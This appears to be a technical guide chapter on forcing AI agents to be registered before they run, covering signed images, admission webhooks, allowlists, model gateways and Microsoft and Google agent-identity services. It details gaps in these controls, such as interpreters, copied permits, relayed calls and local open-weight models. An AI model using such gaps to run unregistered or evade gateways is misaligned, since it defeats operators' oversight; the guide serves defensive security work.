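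In a notebook session, a person types code into a live environment and runs it piece by piece, so one session can start many agents. *Event-Based Cost Control In AWS Glue* (Jones, 2024) describes a workflow for controlling the cost of such sessions in AWS Glue, a data-processing service. When CloudTrail logs a new session, the workflow extracts the session ID that an operator needs for a stop request, but by then the session has already started. To register agents before they can act, the company can withhold standing model credentials from the notebook and have each agent obtain its own through the credential service.

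## Admitting only signed and recorded software

A record names the program that may run, but the same name can later refer to different software. Suppose the record for the example company's order-placing subagent contains the image name `order-agent:v1.0.1`. Anyone who can upload to the company's image store could put another program under that name, and the gate would start that program as a registered agent. The record therefore has to identify the exact software, and the company needs evidence of who built it.

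### Digests, signatures and provenance

A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, usually with the SHA-256 algorithm. Changing one character of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same digest. A container image's digest is calculated from a small file that lists the digests of the image's settings and layers, so it identifies the exact contents of the whole image.

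A tag such as `v1.0.1` is a pointer that a developer can move to another image. Google Cloud's *About container image digests* describes a build process that reuses the old tag after a small bug fix. New pods may then run either image, even though nobody has changed the deployment, and a security scan of the first image doesn't cover the second.

A signature links a digest to whoever holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Provenance is a signed statement of which system ran a build, from which source code and with what settings.

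SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for producing and checking provenance. At level 2 of its build track, a verifier can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires protection against outsiders who try to interfere with the build or steal the key that signs the provenance. The current version, 1.2, was announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It adds a track for how an organisation controls changes to source code. Tracks for dependencies and the build environment are still in development.

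### From source code to a signed image

With traditional signing, the company has to protect a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces it with a key that lasts minutes. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the procedure, which would run like this in the company's build pipeline:

1. The pipeline builds the image and calculates its digest.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a token that proves the pipeline's identity.
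3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to that identity.
4. The pipeline signs the digest and the provenance, and uploads the signatures and certificate to Rekor, a log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. The pipeline discards the private key.

Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises storing this proof beside the signature so the verifier doesn't have to query the log at every start. Version 3 of Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, does this by default, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. The tool puts everything needed for an offline check into one bundle.

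The log also helps if someone takes over the pipeline's account. Fulcio would issue that person a valid certificate, but the certificate would appear in a public log. The company would notice only if it monitors the log for signatures that its pipeline didn't make.

### Checking one subagent's image

Suppose the launcher requests a pod with the image `images.example.com/order-agent@sha256:3f9a...`. The admission webhook receives the pod's description and fetches the image's signature bundle and provenance. The security team has already configured it with Sigstore's root keys, one permitted signer, one trusted builder and one expected source repository. The webhook then checks that:

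1. The image reference contains a digest. If it had only a tag, the webhook could check one image and the node could fetch another a moment later.
2. Fulcio issued the certificate, and it names the expected identity (the company's release workflow) and the expected issuer (the service that vouches for that workflow).
3. The signature is valid, and the signed content contains the same digest as the pod's description.
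4. The log entry dates from the few minutes when the certificate was valid.
5. The provenance carries a trusted builder's signature, covers the same digest, and matches the expected repository, build type and settings.

The second check is easy to get wrong because Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who can log in with a supported identity provider. A verifier that accepts any valid Sigstore signature will therefore admit almost anybody's software. This is why the Cosign command in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* takes both the signer's identity and the issuer.

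For the last check, SLSA's *Build* recommends refusing any build setting that the verifier doesn't recognise, because an attacker could use one to add unofficial behaviour to correct source code. Several ordinary events would lead to a refusal:

| What happened | Why the webhook refuses |
|---|---|
| A developer built the image on a laptop and signed it personally | The certificate names the developer and not the release workflow |
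| Someone attached the signature of an approved image to a different one | The signed digest doesn't match |
| Someone ran the trusted builder on an altered copy of the source code | The provenance names another repository |
| Someone added an unfamiliar build setting | The setting isn't among the expected ones |
| The image store didn't answer in time | The webhook has no signature to check and fails closed |

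In *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, the financial technology company Block describes a similar check that it runs in production. Its webhook has 10 seconds to verify every image in a request, and Kubernetes refuses the request if the time runs out. Each verification calls the image store and a key service, so Block keeps the results for an hour. If the example company's subagents shared one image, the company would need one full verification an hour instead of up to 180,000.

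Reusing an earlier check is fairly safe here because the contents behind a digest can't change, although Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted the practice. But if the company stops trusting a signer, the webhook could keep admitting that signer's images for up to an hour. Block also stores refusals for missing signatures, so a developer who signs an image after a refusal may have to wait. It doesn't store temporary failures such as network timeouts. The webhook must still repeat the registration check for every subagent because each has its own record.

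The verifier can also have bugs. OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that Cosign accepted any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions, so an attacker might have passed the fourth check with a log entry for something else. The company has to update the verifier as promptly as any other security software. By August 2026, Cosign had reached v3.1.3, according to NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v2.6.5*.

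### Using Google's Binary Authorization

Binary Authorization is a managed Google Cloud service that does part of this work for GKE, Google's Kubernetes service, and for Cloud Run, which runs containers without a cluster. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* explains that a signer, either a person or an automated process, signs an image's digest after a required step, such as passing a test. Google calls the result an attestation. The public key is stored in a separate resource called an attestor, and a policy lists the attestors required for an image. GKE with Binary Authorization doesn't allow deployment by tag, because a tag doesn't determine which image will run.

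The company could make its registry one of the signers. The registry would sign an image's digest when an owner registered that version of the agent, and GKE would refuse unregistered versions. This controls which versions can run but not individual executions, since one signature permits any number of pods.

Some settings weaken the check. In dry-run mode, the service logs a violation but lets the image run anyway. It always admits images on an exemption list, which can include every image under a given path. An exempt image that contains a general-purpose language could run an agent, so the company should exempt individual digests rather than whole paths where it can. On GKE, separate rules can apply to particular clusters, namespaces and service accounts, but Cloud Run supports only one default rule.

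A related feature, continuous validation, periodically checks the images of pods that are already running. Its provenance check, described in Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check*, is in preview and accepts provenance only from Google's own build service. Continuous validation detects violations only after a pod has started, so it can't replace the check at deployment.

### What a valid signature proves

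A valid Sigstore signature proves that someone who had logged in as a particular identity signed this exact digest at a particular time. The signature doesn't prove that the account's rightful owner was using it, that the person should have signed, or that the software is good, according to Sigstore's threat model. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, warns users not to treat a signature as proof that a package is trustworthy.

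Provenance adds facts about the build, but those facts are only as trustworthy as the build system. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. A signature made afterwards would also have covered that code. SLSA level 3 makes such attacks harder for outsiders but doesn't protect against a malicious insider who runs the platform. SLSA also doesn't assess the quality of the source code, and an image's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies.

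A signature also does not show that anyone registered this execution. A developer with permission to create pods could start the signed order-placing agent by hand, and every signature check would pass. An old version with a known fault keeps its valid signature too. The record handles both cases because it identifies one execution and the one digest its owner currently permits.

If the record already contains the digest, the gate could compare digests without checking signatures. The registry would verify the signature and provenance once, when an owner registered the image. This takes less work, but someone who broke into the registry could register any image. If the gate also checks signatures, the intruder would need the build pipeline's identity as well, and storing the results of those checks keeps the extra work small.

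### The parts of an agent that aren't in the image

For most software, the image largely determines what the program can do. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, standing instructions, tools and skills (bundles of instructions and code it loads for particular tasks). Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent approved for writing code and running tests that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent would still pass an image check because its image hasn't changed.

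Zhou's remedy is to separate what an agent is able to do from the context in which it chooses what to do. A certificate holds a digest of the tool configuration, with each tool's name, version, permissions and own digest. Written simply, the rule is

SHA-256(tools now) = SHA-256(tools at registration),

and the agent loses access if the two differ. The list must be in a standard order and format, or harmless rearrangements would change the digest. The company can extend the same idea to other components, but not to all of them:

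| Part of the agent | What the record can hold | What can change after the check | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Its digest | Code that the program downloads later | Restrict downloads |
| Model on the company's own machines | A digest of the model files | Someone replaces the files | Verify them whenever the model loads |
| Model run by an outside provider | The provider, name and version | The provider changes the model behind the name | Ask for a fixed version and repeat test prompts |
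| Standing instructions | A digest of the template | Text inserted at run time | Keep the template read-only and log the insertions |
| Skills | A digest of each directory | Edits and new skills | Verify each skill whenever it loads |
| Tool list | A digest of names, versions and permissions | The agent gains a tool | Compare the list again before each use |
| Code of a remote tool | A digest of its public description | The tool's operator changes the code | Limit the tool's credentials and data |
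| Memory, documents and messages | Nothing useful in advance | Everything | Limit permissions and keep logs |

The component that calculates the current digest has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent reported its own tool list, a compromised agent could send the registered list while using a longer one. The launcher should therefore supply the instructions and skills as read-only files and calculate the digest from those files.

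Signing tools for models and skills have quickly become available. The Open Source Security Foundation launched the OpenSSF Model Signing format in June 2025 (OpenSSF, 2025). One signature can cover a whole directory, which is useful because models often consist of many files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline sign its models with a short-lived certificate, as the build pipeline does with images.

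The chipmaker NVIDIA uses the same format for skills. Its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes one signature file that covers a skill's instructions, scripts and supporting files. A company could sign its agents' standing instructions the same way by keeping them in a skill directory. NVIDIA's *Agent skill trust pipeline* tells users to verify the signature before installing a skill, but an agent or a developer could edit the skill afterwards. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) notes that skills change in place, and that an ordinary digest can't show whether the author changed the instructions, the code or the tools. It proposes a separate fingerprint for each. That would help a reviewer, but the gate needs only the ordinary digest because it should refuse any unregistered change.

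*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work across organisations, goes further by having a tool's operator sign a statement that a particular agent may use the tool. The agent includes this statement in its registration record, so someone reading the record can check the authorisation instead of relying on the agent's owner. But the operator can still change how the tool works after signing.

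Models that outside providers run are the largest gap. The company never receives the model files, so it can't calculate their digest. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. Zhou proposes replaying recorded requests and comparing the answers. If a substituted model gave a detectably different answer to a share ε of requests, it would pass n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)^n. After 100 passes, the company could be 95% confident that ε is below about 3%. This test is harder to use with models that answer the same request differently each time, and Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models. The test also detects a substitution only after the model has been in use.

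The build pipeline can keep registration quick by registering small edits automatically and requiring human approval only for new tools or wider permissions. Even then, the digests can't predict behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can't show whether an agent's actions match what its principal intended.

### A signed registration permit

The gate can check a registration without contacting the registry if the launcher brings a permit that the registry has signed. A permit for the order-placing subagents might contain:

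```json
{
  "permit": "p-7731",
  "image": "sha256:3f9a...",
  "configuration": "sha256:b20c...",
  "owner": "orders-team",
  "max_running": 20,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:00:00Z"
}
```

The gate holds the registry's public key. It refuses the request if the signature is invalid, the permit has expired, either digest differs from what the launcher wants to start, or 20 instances are already running. A developer who changes the limit from 20 to 200 invalidates the signature. Zhou's certificate is similar, but it limits an agent's request rate and how many levels of subagents it can create, rather than the number of instances.

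A signed permit can still be copied. Suppose the permit ends up in a log that another team can read, and the deployment services in the company's three cloud accounts accept the same permits as the cluster. The signature would be valid at all four gates, and each gate counts only its own instances, so together they could admit 80 instances. All of them would appear to belong to the orders team.

To prevent this, the permit should also name the gate that may accept it and the account that may present it. In the cluster, the webhook already checks which account is making the request. Elsewhere, the registry can put the launcher's public key in the permit, and the launcher can sign each request with its private key, which agents must not be able to access. A thief with only the permit couldn't produce that signature. Each signed request should also include a new execution ID, and the gate should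 refuse any ID it has already seen, so that a thief can't reuse a copied request.

The same problem can occur even if nothing is stolen. If the cluster runs three copies of the webhook and each keeps its own count, together they could admit 60 instances. The copies need to share one counter that checks the limit and adds the new instance in a single step.

A single permit can cover many executions even if nobody copies it. With subagents that run for 40 seconds, 20 at a time, one permit could cover 1,800 executions in an hour. The launcher therefore still has to write a record of each execution that includes the permit's ID. Alternatively, the registry can write each record in advance and issue a permit for that single execution. A later section covers issuing such permits in blocks.

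A permit's cancellation also doesn't take effect immediately. A gate that doesn't contact the registry will accept the permit until it expires, unless someone sends the gate a list of cancelled permits. A five-minute expiry time would limit the delay to five minutes, but subagents already running would continue after that.

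## Controlling which programs may run on laptops and servers

The example company's 500 laptops have no equivalent of the cluster's API server. When an employee opens a program, the operating system starts it, so the gate has to be in the operating system. With application allowlisting, the operating system checks each program against a set of rules before running it and blocks anything the rules don't allow.

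### How an allowlist decides

Microsoft's main tool for this on Windows is App Control for Business. Suppose a developer downloads a coding agent and opens it. Before any of the agent's code runs, Windows calculates the file's hash (its digest), checks its signature and compares both with the company's policy. If no rule allows the program, Windows refuses to start it and logs the refusal. Rules can identify a program in several ways:

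| Rule | What it matches | When the program updates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The signer, and optionally the product and version | The rule usually still works | A broad rule admits everything that publisher signs |
| Hash | The file's exact contents | Windows blocks the new version until someone adds it | Constant upkeep |
| Path | The file's location | The rule still works | Anyone who can write to that location can put another program there |

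Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker*, about an older Windows tool, describes publisher rules as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules. Publisher rules work only for signed files. Hash rules are a poor fit for programs that update themselves, as many coding agents do, because their files may change without the administrator's knowledge, as Microsoft's *Use code signing for better control and protection* warns. A publisher rule avoids this problem, but the company can't tell from the rule which version is running.

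AppLocker is a weaker gate than App Control. By default, its policies cover only code that starts in a user's context, so they could miss an agent running as a system service. Microsoft recommends App Control when the goal is robust protection against a threat.

On Linux, a tool called fapolicyd does a similar job. When someone tries to run a file, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, waits for fapolicyd to allow or refuse it. The usual rules trust software installed by the system's package manager and refuse programs that a user downloaded separately. If fapolicyd stops, programs start unchecked, so the company should monitor it.

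Government guidance supports blocking programs by default and allowing only approved ones. NIST calls this approach "deny-all, permit-by-exception" in its catalogue of controls. Application control is one of Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures. Microsoft says it involves identifying the approved applications, writing rules that let only those run, managing changes to the rules and checking them often. Australia's cyber security agency accepts rules based on a file's hash, publisher or path, but accepts path rules only where file permissions protect the location.

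### Linking the allowlist to the registry

An allowlist entry has no owner, expiry date or stop method, so the company still needs a record for each agent. It can connect these records to the allowlist through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices. Microsoft explains that Intune can mark every application it deploys, and App Control can treat the marked applications as approved. If the company deploys an agent through Intune only after someone has registered it, a copy that an employee downloads separately has no mark and won't start unless another rule allows it.

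App Control can also allow programs to run based on their reputation, according to CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune*. That helps with ordinary software, but a popular coding agent may have a good reputation even though nobody at the company has registered it, so a company that requires registration should leave this option off.

### Interpreters that run unapproved scripts

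An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from text and carries them out. Python, Node.js and command shells such as PowerShell are common examples. When a developer runs a Python script, the operating system checks Python, finds it on the allowlist and starts it. Python then reads the script as data, so the operating system may never check the script itself against the allowlist.

The central weakness of allowlisting for agents is that many agents are scripts, which run through another program. OpenClaw, an agent that people host on their own machines, runs on Node.js. If a company approves Node.js so that its web developers can work, it has also approved the program that runs OpenClaw.

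Four measures narrow the gap, at some cost to developers:

| Measure | How it works | What it misses | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script enforcement | The interpreter asks the operating system whether a script may run | Interpreters that don't ask | Someone must sign or approve scripts again after each edit |
| Restricted language mode | PowerShell runs unapproved scripts with most advanced functions turned off | Other interpreters, and whatever simple commands can do | Some build and administration scripts fail |
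| Vendor block lists | The policy refuses tools known to run other people's code | Tools that nobody has added yet | Some of the tools are useful for ordinary work |
| Removing interpreters | Nothing is left to run the script | Interpreters inside other programs | Impossible for people who write software in those languages |

Script enforcement requires support from the interpreter. PowerShell supports App Control, but Windows doesn't check ordinary batch files this way. The company should test the exact versions of Python and Node.js on its laptops before relying on enforcement. Fapolicyd depends less on the interpreter because it can also block an interpreter from opening an untrusted script file. It still can't check code that the interpreter doesn't read from a file.

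Choosing what to block is awkward. Microsoft recommends blocking powershell.exe, msbuild.exe and wscript.exe unless the business requires them, because attackers can use them to get around the rules. But MSBuild is a standard tool for building Windows software, so developers who use it every day would need an exception.

### Coding agents on the developers' laptops

Suppose 150 of the 500 laptops belong to developers, and the company approves one coding agent for them. Each developer starts six sessions a day, and each session starts four subagents. That makes 150 × 6 × (1 + 4) = 4,500 executions a day, all permitted by one allowlist entry.

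Windows checks the agent's program file each time a developer opens it, and the result is the same every time. It doesn't issue an execution ID or record what started the session. If the subagents run inside the agent's own process, Windows has no new program to check. If they start as separate processes from the same file, the same rule allows each one.

Coding agents also create new programs as they work. An agent may write, compile and run code several times an hour, and each compiled program has a new hash and usually no signature. A strict allowlist would block all of these programs, along with everything developers compile themselves. The company could easily add a path rule to exempt the folder where developers build software, but then any agent that someone puts in that folder could run. It could instead move building and testing into containers in the cluster, where the admission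 gate applies, but developers would then need a network connection and would probably wait longer for each test.

Hooks can supply the missing records for the approved agent. A hook is a command that the agent's program runs at a set point, such as before it uses a tool. Microsoft's documentation on protecting Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI links to their hooks. A company using the agent could have one hook request a record when a session starts and another refuse tool use if there is no record. Developers must not be able to change these settings, and the company has to trust the agent's program to run the hooks. An unapproved agent wouldn't run them.

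### Microsoft's discovery and blocking of local agents

In February, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warned that OpenClaw was appearing in company pilots with limited built-in security controls. In May, Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* announced a preview page called Shadow AI in Microsoft's admin center. The page finds OpenClaw on Windows devices that Intune manages and lets an administrator block it. Microsoft says the block covers "common ways of running it" and can take from 15 minutes to 8 hours to apply, so an unregistered agent could run for a full workday before it is blocked.

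Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline*, a set of recommended settings against OpenClaw, shows why such blocking is imprecise. Its two firewall rules stop Node.js from making outbound connections when it runs from two standard folders. Microsoft cautions that the settings might not block every way of running an agent and might affect other software. This is because the rules apply to all Node.js programs that run from those folders and no others. An agent under these rules can still start, but it can't reach a remote model through a blocked copy of Node.js.

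Discovery has expanded much faster. In June, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced that Microsoft's Defender security software could find more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS. By November the number was 60, according to *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), a summary of Dark Reading's reporting. Microsoft's documentation mentions only Windows, so a company with Macs should test whether Defender finds agents on them.

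These numbers count each combination of user, device and agent type once, which is how Microsoft defines an agent in Defender's inventory. Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore appears once, and the company's 4,500 daily executions would appear as 150 entries. An operator can use the inventory to find out which developers use an agent, but not what is running now. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), an Intune specialist's review of the November announcements, notes that the announcements don't explain how Intune's discovery works or what counts as an agent.

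Microsoft is also previewing a broader way to restrict unapproved agents. Intune can mark a laptop as noncompliant if it has a restricted application, and an employer's sign-in rules can then cut that laptop off from company resources (Microsoft, 2026). *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (Microsoft, 2026) says the restriction applies to the whole device, even when the agent isn't running. Employees have a strong reason to remove the application because they lose access until they do. However, Windows doesn't stop the agent, which can still read local files and use a personal model account.

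The preview also can't select editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, the main source of Node.js software, and many coding agents come in one of these forms. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* concludes that the policy suits desktop applications much better than command-line tools. It adds that the application inventory the policy relies on is off until an administrator sets it up, and that active devices report only several times a day.

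Defender's runtime protection instead inspects what an agent does and can block malicious instructions before the agent acts on them. Microsoft has made it generally available on Windows. In June, Miller (2026) described the range of agents it covers as "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*. Burgerhout's list in November included Claude Code, two GitHub Copilot products, Claude Desktop, OpenClaw and ChatGPT's desktop versions. Runtime protection is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't check registration, so an unregistered agent that does nothing malicious could still run.

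Microsoft Execution Containers, now generally available on Windows 11, is the closest thing to a registration gate on a laptop. Before starting a task, a supported agent requests a container with certain permissions. Windows refuses if the request exceeds the maximum set in Intune by the company managing the laptop. In Microsoft's example, an agent can work in a project's folder but can't open a folder of credentials. The first supported agents are GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex CLI.

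Windows compares permissions before each contained task and enforces the limits, so the agent can't ignore them. But it doesn't look for a registration record, and it can't check unsupported agents because they never make the request. If the request carried an execution ID and Windows refused any ID without a valid record, the check would be a registration gate for supported agents.

### Where an allowlist is enough

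Allowlisting works best on a server with a fixed purpose. Suppose the company has a server that runs only one invoice-reading agent. It needs only a few programs, which change perhaps once a month, and nobody compiles software on it. The company can remove the interpreters it doesn't need and keep the agent's own files where only the deployment service can change them. Anything else that someone tries to start is then almost certainly unregistered, and blocking it disrupts very little legitimate work.

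Even there, the list approves a program, not each execution of it. The server should run the agent as a single service with one instance, and a small launcher should obtain a new record before every start, including restarts after a crash. If the company also restricted who may run the agent's program, the list would allow it to start only through that launcher. Cluster machines are meant to run many different containers, so they need more than one kind of gate. An allowlist can cover the programs outside the containers, while admission control covers the containers.

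An administrator of the machine could replace an unsigned App Control policy. If the policy is signed, Windows accepts a replacement only if an authorised key has signed it. The company should keep that key away from the machines and from any agent. Before enforcing the policy, the company should run it in audit mode, in which Windows logs the programs it would have blocked but lets them run. After a few weeks, the company can use the logs to find legitimate programs missing from the list.

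A strict list of approved programs suits the 350 laptops that don't belong to developers nearly as well as it suits the server. Most of these laptops' users don't need Python or a compiler, so the list can stop them from installing a desktop agent. Agents in browser extensions and office add-ins run inside approved applications, so the company has to restrict the extensions and add-ins separately.

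An allowlist on the developers' laptops can block agents that arrive as ordinary applications, but it can't distinguish an unregistered agent written in Python from the Python programs that developers write and run. Removing an agent from the list keeps it from starting again, but sessions already open continue until someone ends the process or turns off the laptop. The company should also withhold model and tool access from any agent on these laptops that has no record. Personally owned laptops are outside all of these controls unless their owners let the company manage them.

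## Requiring a registered identity for every model and tool call

The company can deny unregistered agents access to models and tools at its model gateway. An agent needs a model to decide what to do next and tools to act on that decision, so a gate on model and tool calls controls most of what it does, even if it started on a laptop or inside the orchestrator's process, where no other gate would have caught it.

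In the simplest version, the launcher gives each subagent a credential tied to its execution record. The subagent sends this credential with every request, and the gateway looks up the record. If the record is valid, the gateway adds the model provider's key, which the subagent never receives, and forwards the request.

### Stopping an agent at its next call

Admission control and allowlists check an agent when it starts. A gateway checks it again at every model or tool call, so an operator can cut the agent off by cancelling its record, without knowing which machine it runs on. Calls also fail once the record expires, even if the agent is still running.

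If each subagent makes a call every four seconds, the first refusal comes an average of two seconds after cancellation, and at most four. Cancelling all 2,000 records would cut off every running subagent within four seconds. Withdrawing the looping AgentCore agent's permissions took much longer.

This speed depends on cancellations reaching the gateway immediately. With 500 calls a second, the company may want to store and reuse lookup results. If the gateway keeps each result for 30 seconds, a cancelled subagent could continue for up to 34 seconds, which is most of its running time. A gateway that checks only a token's signature and expiry date has the same weakness. It is better for the gateway to hold the 2,000 valid IDs in memory and for the registry to send it each cancellation.

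### Google's Agent Gateway

Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud service, checks agents' traffic in this way. Its outbound mode covers calls from agents to tools, models and other agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, each agent gets its own identity under SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs and proving those names cryptographically. By default, the agent and the gateway verify each other's identities with certificates, and the agent must also prove that it holds the private key tied to its token, so a copied token doesn't work without the key.

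Agent Registry is Google's directory of approved agents, tools and other services. Many of the tools are MCP servers, which offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to agents. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network*, a tutorial, explains how the gateway uses the directory. Suppose the company ran its order-placing agent on Agent Runtime, Google's service for hosting agents:

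1. The agent sends a request to the order tool, and the gateway intercepts it.
2. The gateway asks a separate service, Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), for a decision. This is the authorisation callout.
3. IAP compares the agent's identity with the access policy on the order tool's entry in Agent Registry.
4. IAP answers "allow" if the policy gives this agent permission to reach the tool, and "deny" if it doesn't.
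5. The gateway forwards an allowed request, after any content checks that the company has set up. It answers a denied one with a 403 error.

The refusal in the last step happens only after an administrator has moved the gateway from dry-run mode to enforcement.

A companion tutorial from Google states that the gateway denies requests from unregistered sources and to unregistered destinations. This control is weaker than a registration gate in several ways.

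Google automatically registers every agent on Agent Runtime. The list of agents deployed there is therefore complete, but nobody has to name an owner or a way to stop the agent first. Automatic registration works like a cluster webhook that writes a record for every pod and so never refuses one.

The rule for destinations is also looser than the tutorial suggests. According to Google Cloud's October documentation, an agent can reach an unregistered destination if an access policy names the destination's web address. A company that wants every tool registered should therefore forbid such policies.

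The largest gap is coverage, because the gateway handles requests from "agents configured to use the gateway", and in the tutorial a developer makes that choice in the agent's deployment script. According to the August version of Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, an administrator can address this with an organisation policy that restricts agents to approved gateways, using the custom constraints described earlier for virtual machines. As before, only a central team should be able to change that policy.

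Outbound mode works only for agents on Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product. The example company's subagents run in a Kubernetes cluster, so the company would have to move them or use a different gateway. Inbound mode covers clients such as Claude Code calling agents hosted on Google Cloud. But Agent Registry and the access policies don't apply to inbound traffic, so an agent on a laptop wouldn't be blocked for being unregistered.

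In Google's tutorial, all executions of a deployed agent share one identity. If an operator stopped one faulty execution by withdrawing that identity's permission, the others would lose access too. The gateway can also pass authorisation decisions to a customer's own service, so the company could fix this by using its registry as that service. The launcher would attach a signed execution ID to the agent's requests, and the registry would refuse any request whose ID had no valid record.

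### Making the gateway unavoidable

A gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it. To make agents use the gateway, the company has to keep the model credentials inside it, block other ways out of the network, and prevent agents from sharing identities.

Credentials come first because they are the easiest to get wrong. Before the gateway existed, developers probably put provider keys in configuration files, build pipelines and notebooks, and those keys work until someone cancels them. The company should cancel all the old keys and issue new ones that only the gateway can read. It can then compare the provider's bill with the gateway's log. If the provider charged for 1,000,000 calls and the gateway forwarded 990,000, then 10,000 calls used a company key without going through the gateway. Tool credentials need the same treatment, because if the order system accepts a password that agents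 know, they can place orders without the gateway.

Blocking other outbound traffic matters because an agent may have a key the company never issued. In the cluster, network rules can let agent pods connect only to the gateway. The tools behind the gateway need similar limits, since a tool that can fetch any web address can also send a request to another provider's model. Laptops are harder to restrict because employees need the web. The company can block the addresses of known model providers there, but the list will always be incomplete.

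If agents shared an identity, one record could cover many of them. Tying each credential to a private key prevents simple copying, provided the agent can't read the key. It doesn't prevent a registered orchestrator from relaying calls for unregistered subagents, because the gateway would receive valid requests from a registered agent. Limiting calls makes relaying less useful. A subagent that runs for 40 seconds normally makes about ten calls, so a limit of 20 per execution would let one record serve roughly two subagents. The orchestrator needs its own limit, low enough that it can't do its subagents' work.

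### What a gateway can't stop

An agent can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machine. It then needs no model provider, so its reasoning never passes through the gateway. It still has to use the gateway to reach the company's tools, if those tools accept requests only from the gateway. But it could read and change local files without the gateway recording it.

Keys from other providers are a similar problem. An employee can pay for a personal model account and use it from a laptop on a home network, where the company's network rules may not apply. In that case, limiting the data on the laptop helps more than making the gateway stricter.

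Cancelling a record also doesn't interrupt work already in progress. If a subagent has asked a tool to process 10,000 orders in one request, the tool may continue for ten minutes after the cancellation. A script the agent started on its own machine continues too. The company can reduce the work done after a cancellation by making tools work in small batches and check the record before each one. With batches of 50, the tool would process at most 50 more orders.

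An agent's process keeps running after a call is refused, and the agent may try another way to finish its task. The platform should therefore also stop the process when a cancelled agent's call is refused.

### Microsoft's identities, gateway and instructions

Microsoft spreads these functions across several products. Entra Agent ID, part of its identity service, gives agents their own accounts, called agent identities. According to Microsoft, every agent identity in a tenant (a customer's Entra directory) comes from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for requesting access tokens.

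Agents made from the same blueprint depend on the same secret because the blueprint holds their credentials. Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026) adds that permissions granted to a blueprint pass to every identity created from it. If someone stole the blueprint's credentials, the company would have to treat every agent made from it as compromised.

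An administrator can use Conditional Access, Entra's rules for sign-ins, to refuse tokens to agent identities. Microsoft says this stops existing and new identities from authenticating but doesn't stop anyone from creating them. Conditional Access requires a paid licence. The rule works much like a gateway for any service that accepts only Entra tokens, but an agent with an ordinary provider key wouldn't need an Entra token.

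The company could turn Conditional Access into a registration check. Microsoft describes custom attributes that administrators can attach to agent identities, including one for approval status. If the registry alone could set that attribute, a policy could refuse tokens to every agent identity not marked as approved. An unregistered agent would have an account but couldn't sign in with it.

The AI gateway in Foundry plays a smaller part because its "Block" action for custom agents doesn't cover the calls an agent makes. A caller who knows the agent's original address may also be able to bypass the gateway, so the company should close that address to everything except the gateway.

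Other parts of the arrangement depend on staff doing as Microsoft advises:

| Part of the arrangement | Who or what enforces it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identities come only from blueprints | Entra | An agent runs without an Entra identity, using a provider key or a person's login |
| Agents can't hold certain high-risk permissions | Entra | An agent does damage with ordinary permissions |
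| Blocked identities get no tokens | Entra, once an administrator writes the policy | Someone creates more identities |
| "Block" on a custom agent | The Foundry gateway | The agent continues its current work |
| One identity for each agent | Nobody; Microsoft recommends it | Several agents share an identity |
| Registering a blueprint in Agent 365 | Nobody; Microsoft instructs staff to do it after creating the blueprint | The blueprint stays out of the registry |
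| Registering agents before use | Nobody; Microsoft instructs staff to do it | An unregistered agent runs |

The controls in the first four rows can restrict an agent even if its developer ignored all the advice. But none of them checks for a record in Agent 365, so they aren't a registration gate by themselves.

### Who may create agent identities

Having an agent identity shows very little if anyone can create one. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft announced a new setting in customer notice MC1506733 that lets users create agent blueprints without an administrative role. Redmond (2026) reports in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* that the setting is on by default and calls that choice "absolutely not OK".

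Before the change, creating a blueprint required an administrative role or a dedicated developer role. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to 4 November and its expected completion to the end of that month. Carius reports in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint* that a user in at least one tenant created an agent as early as 28 October.

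According to Microsoft, the creator of a blueprint automatically becomes its owner, and owners can create agent identities from it without any special role. An ordinary employee at the example company could therefore set up many agent accounts. Those accounts wouldn't automatically have access to company data, but the registry would have no record of them.

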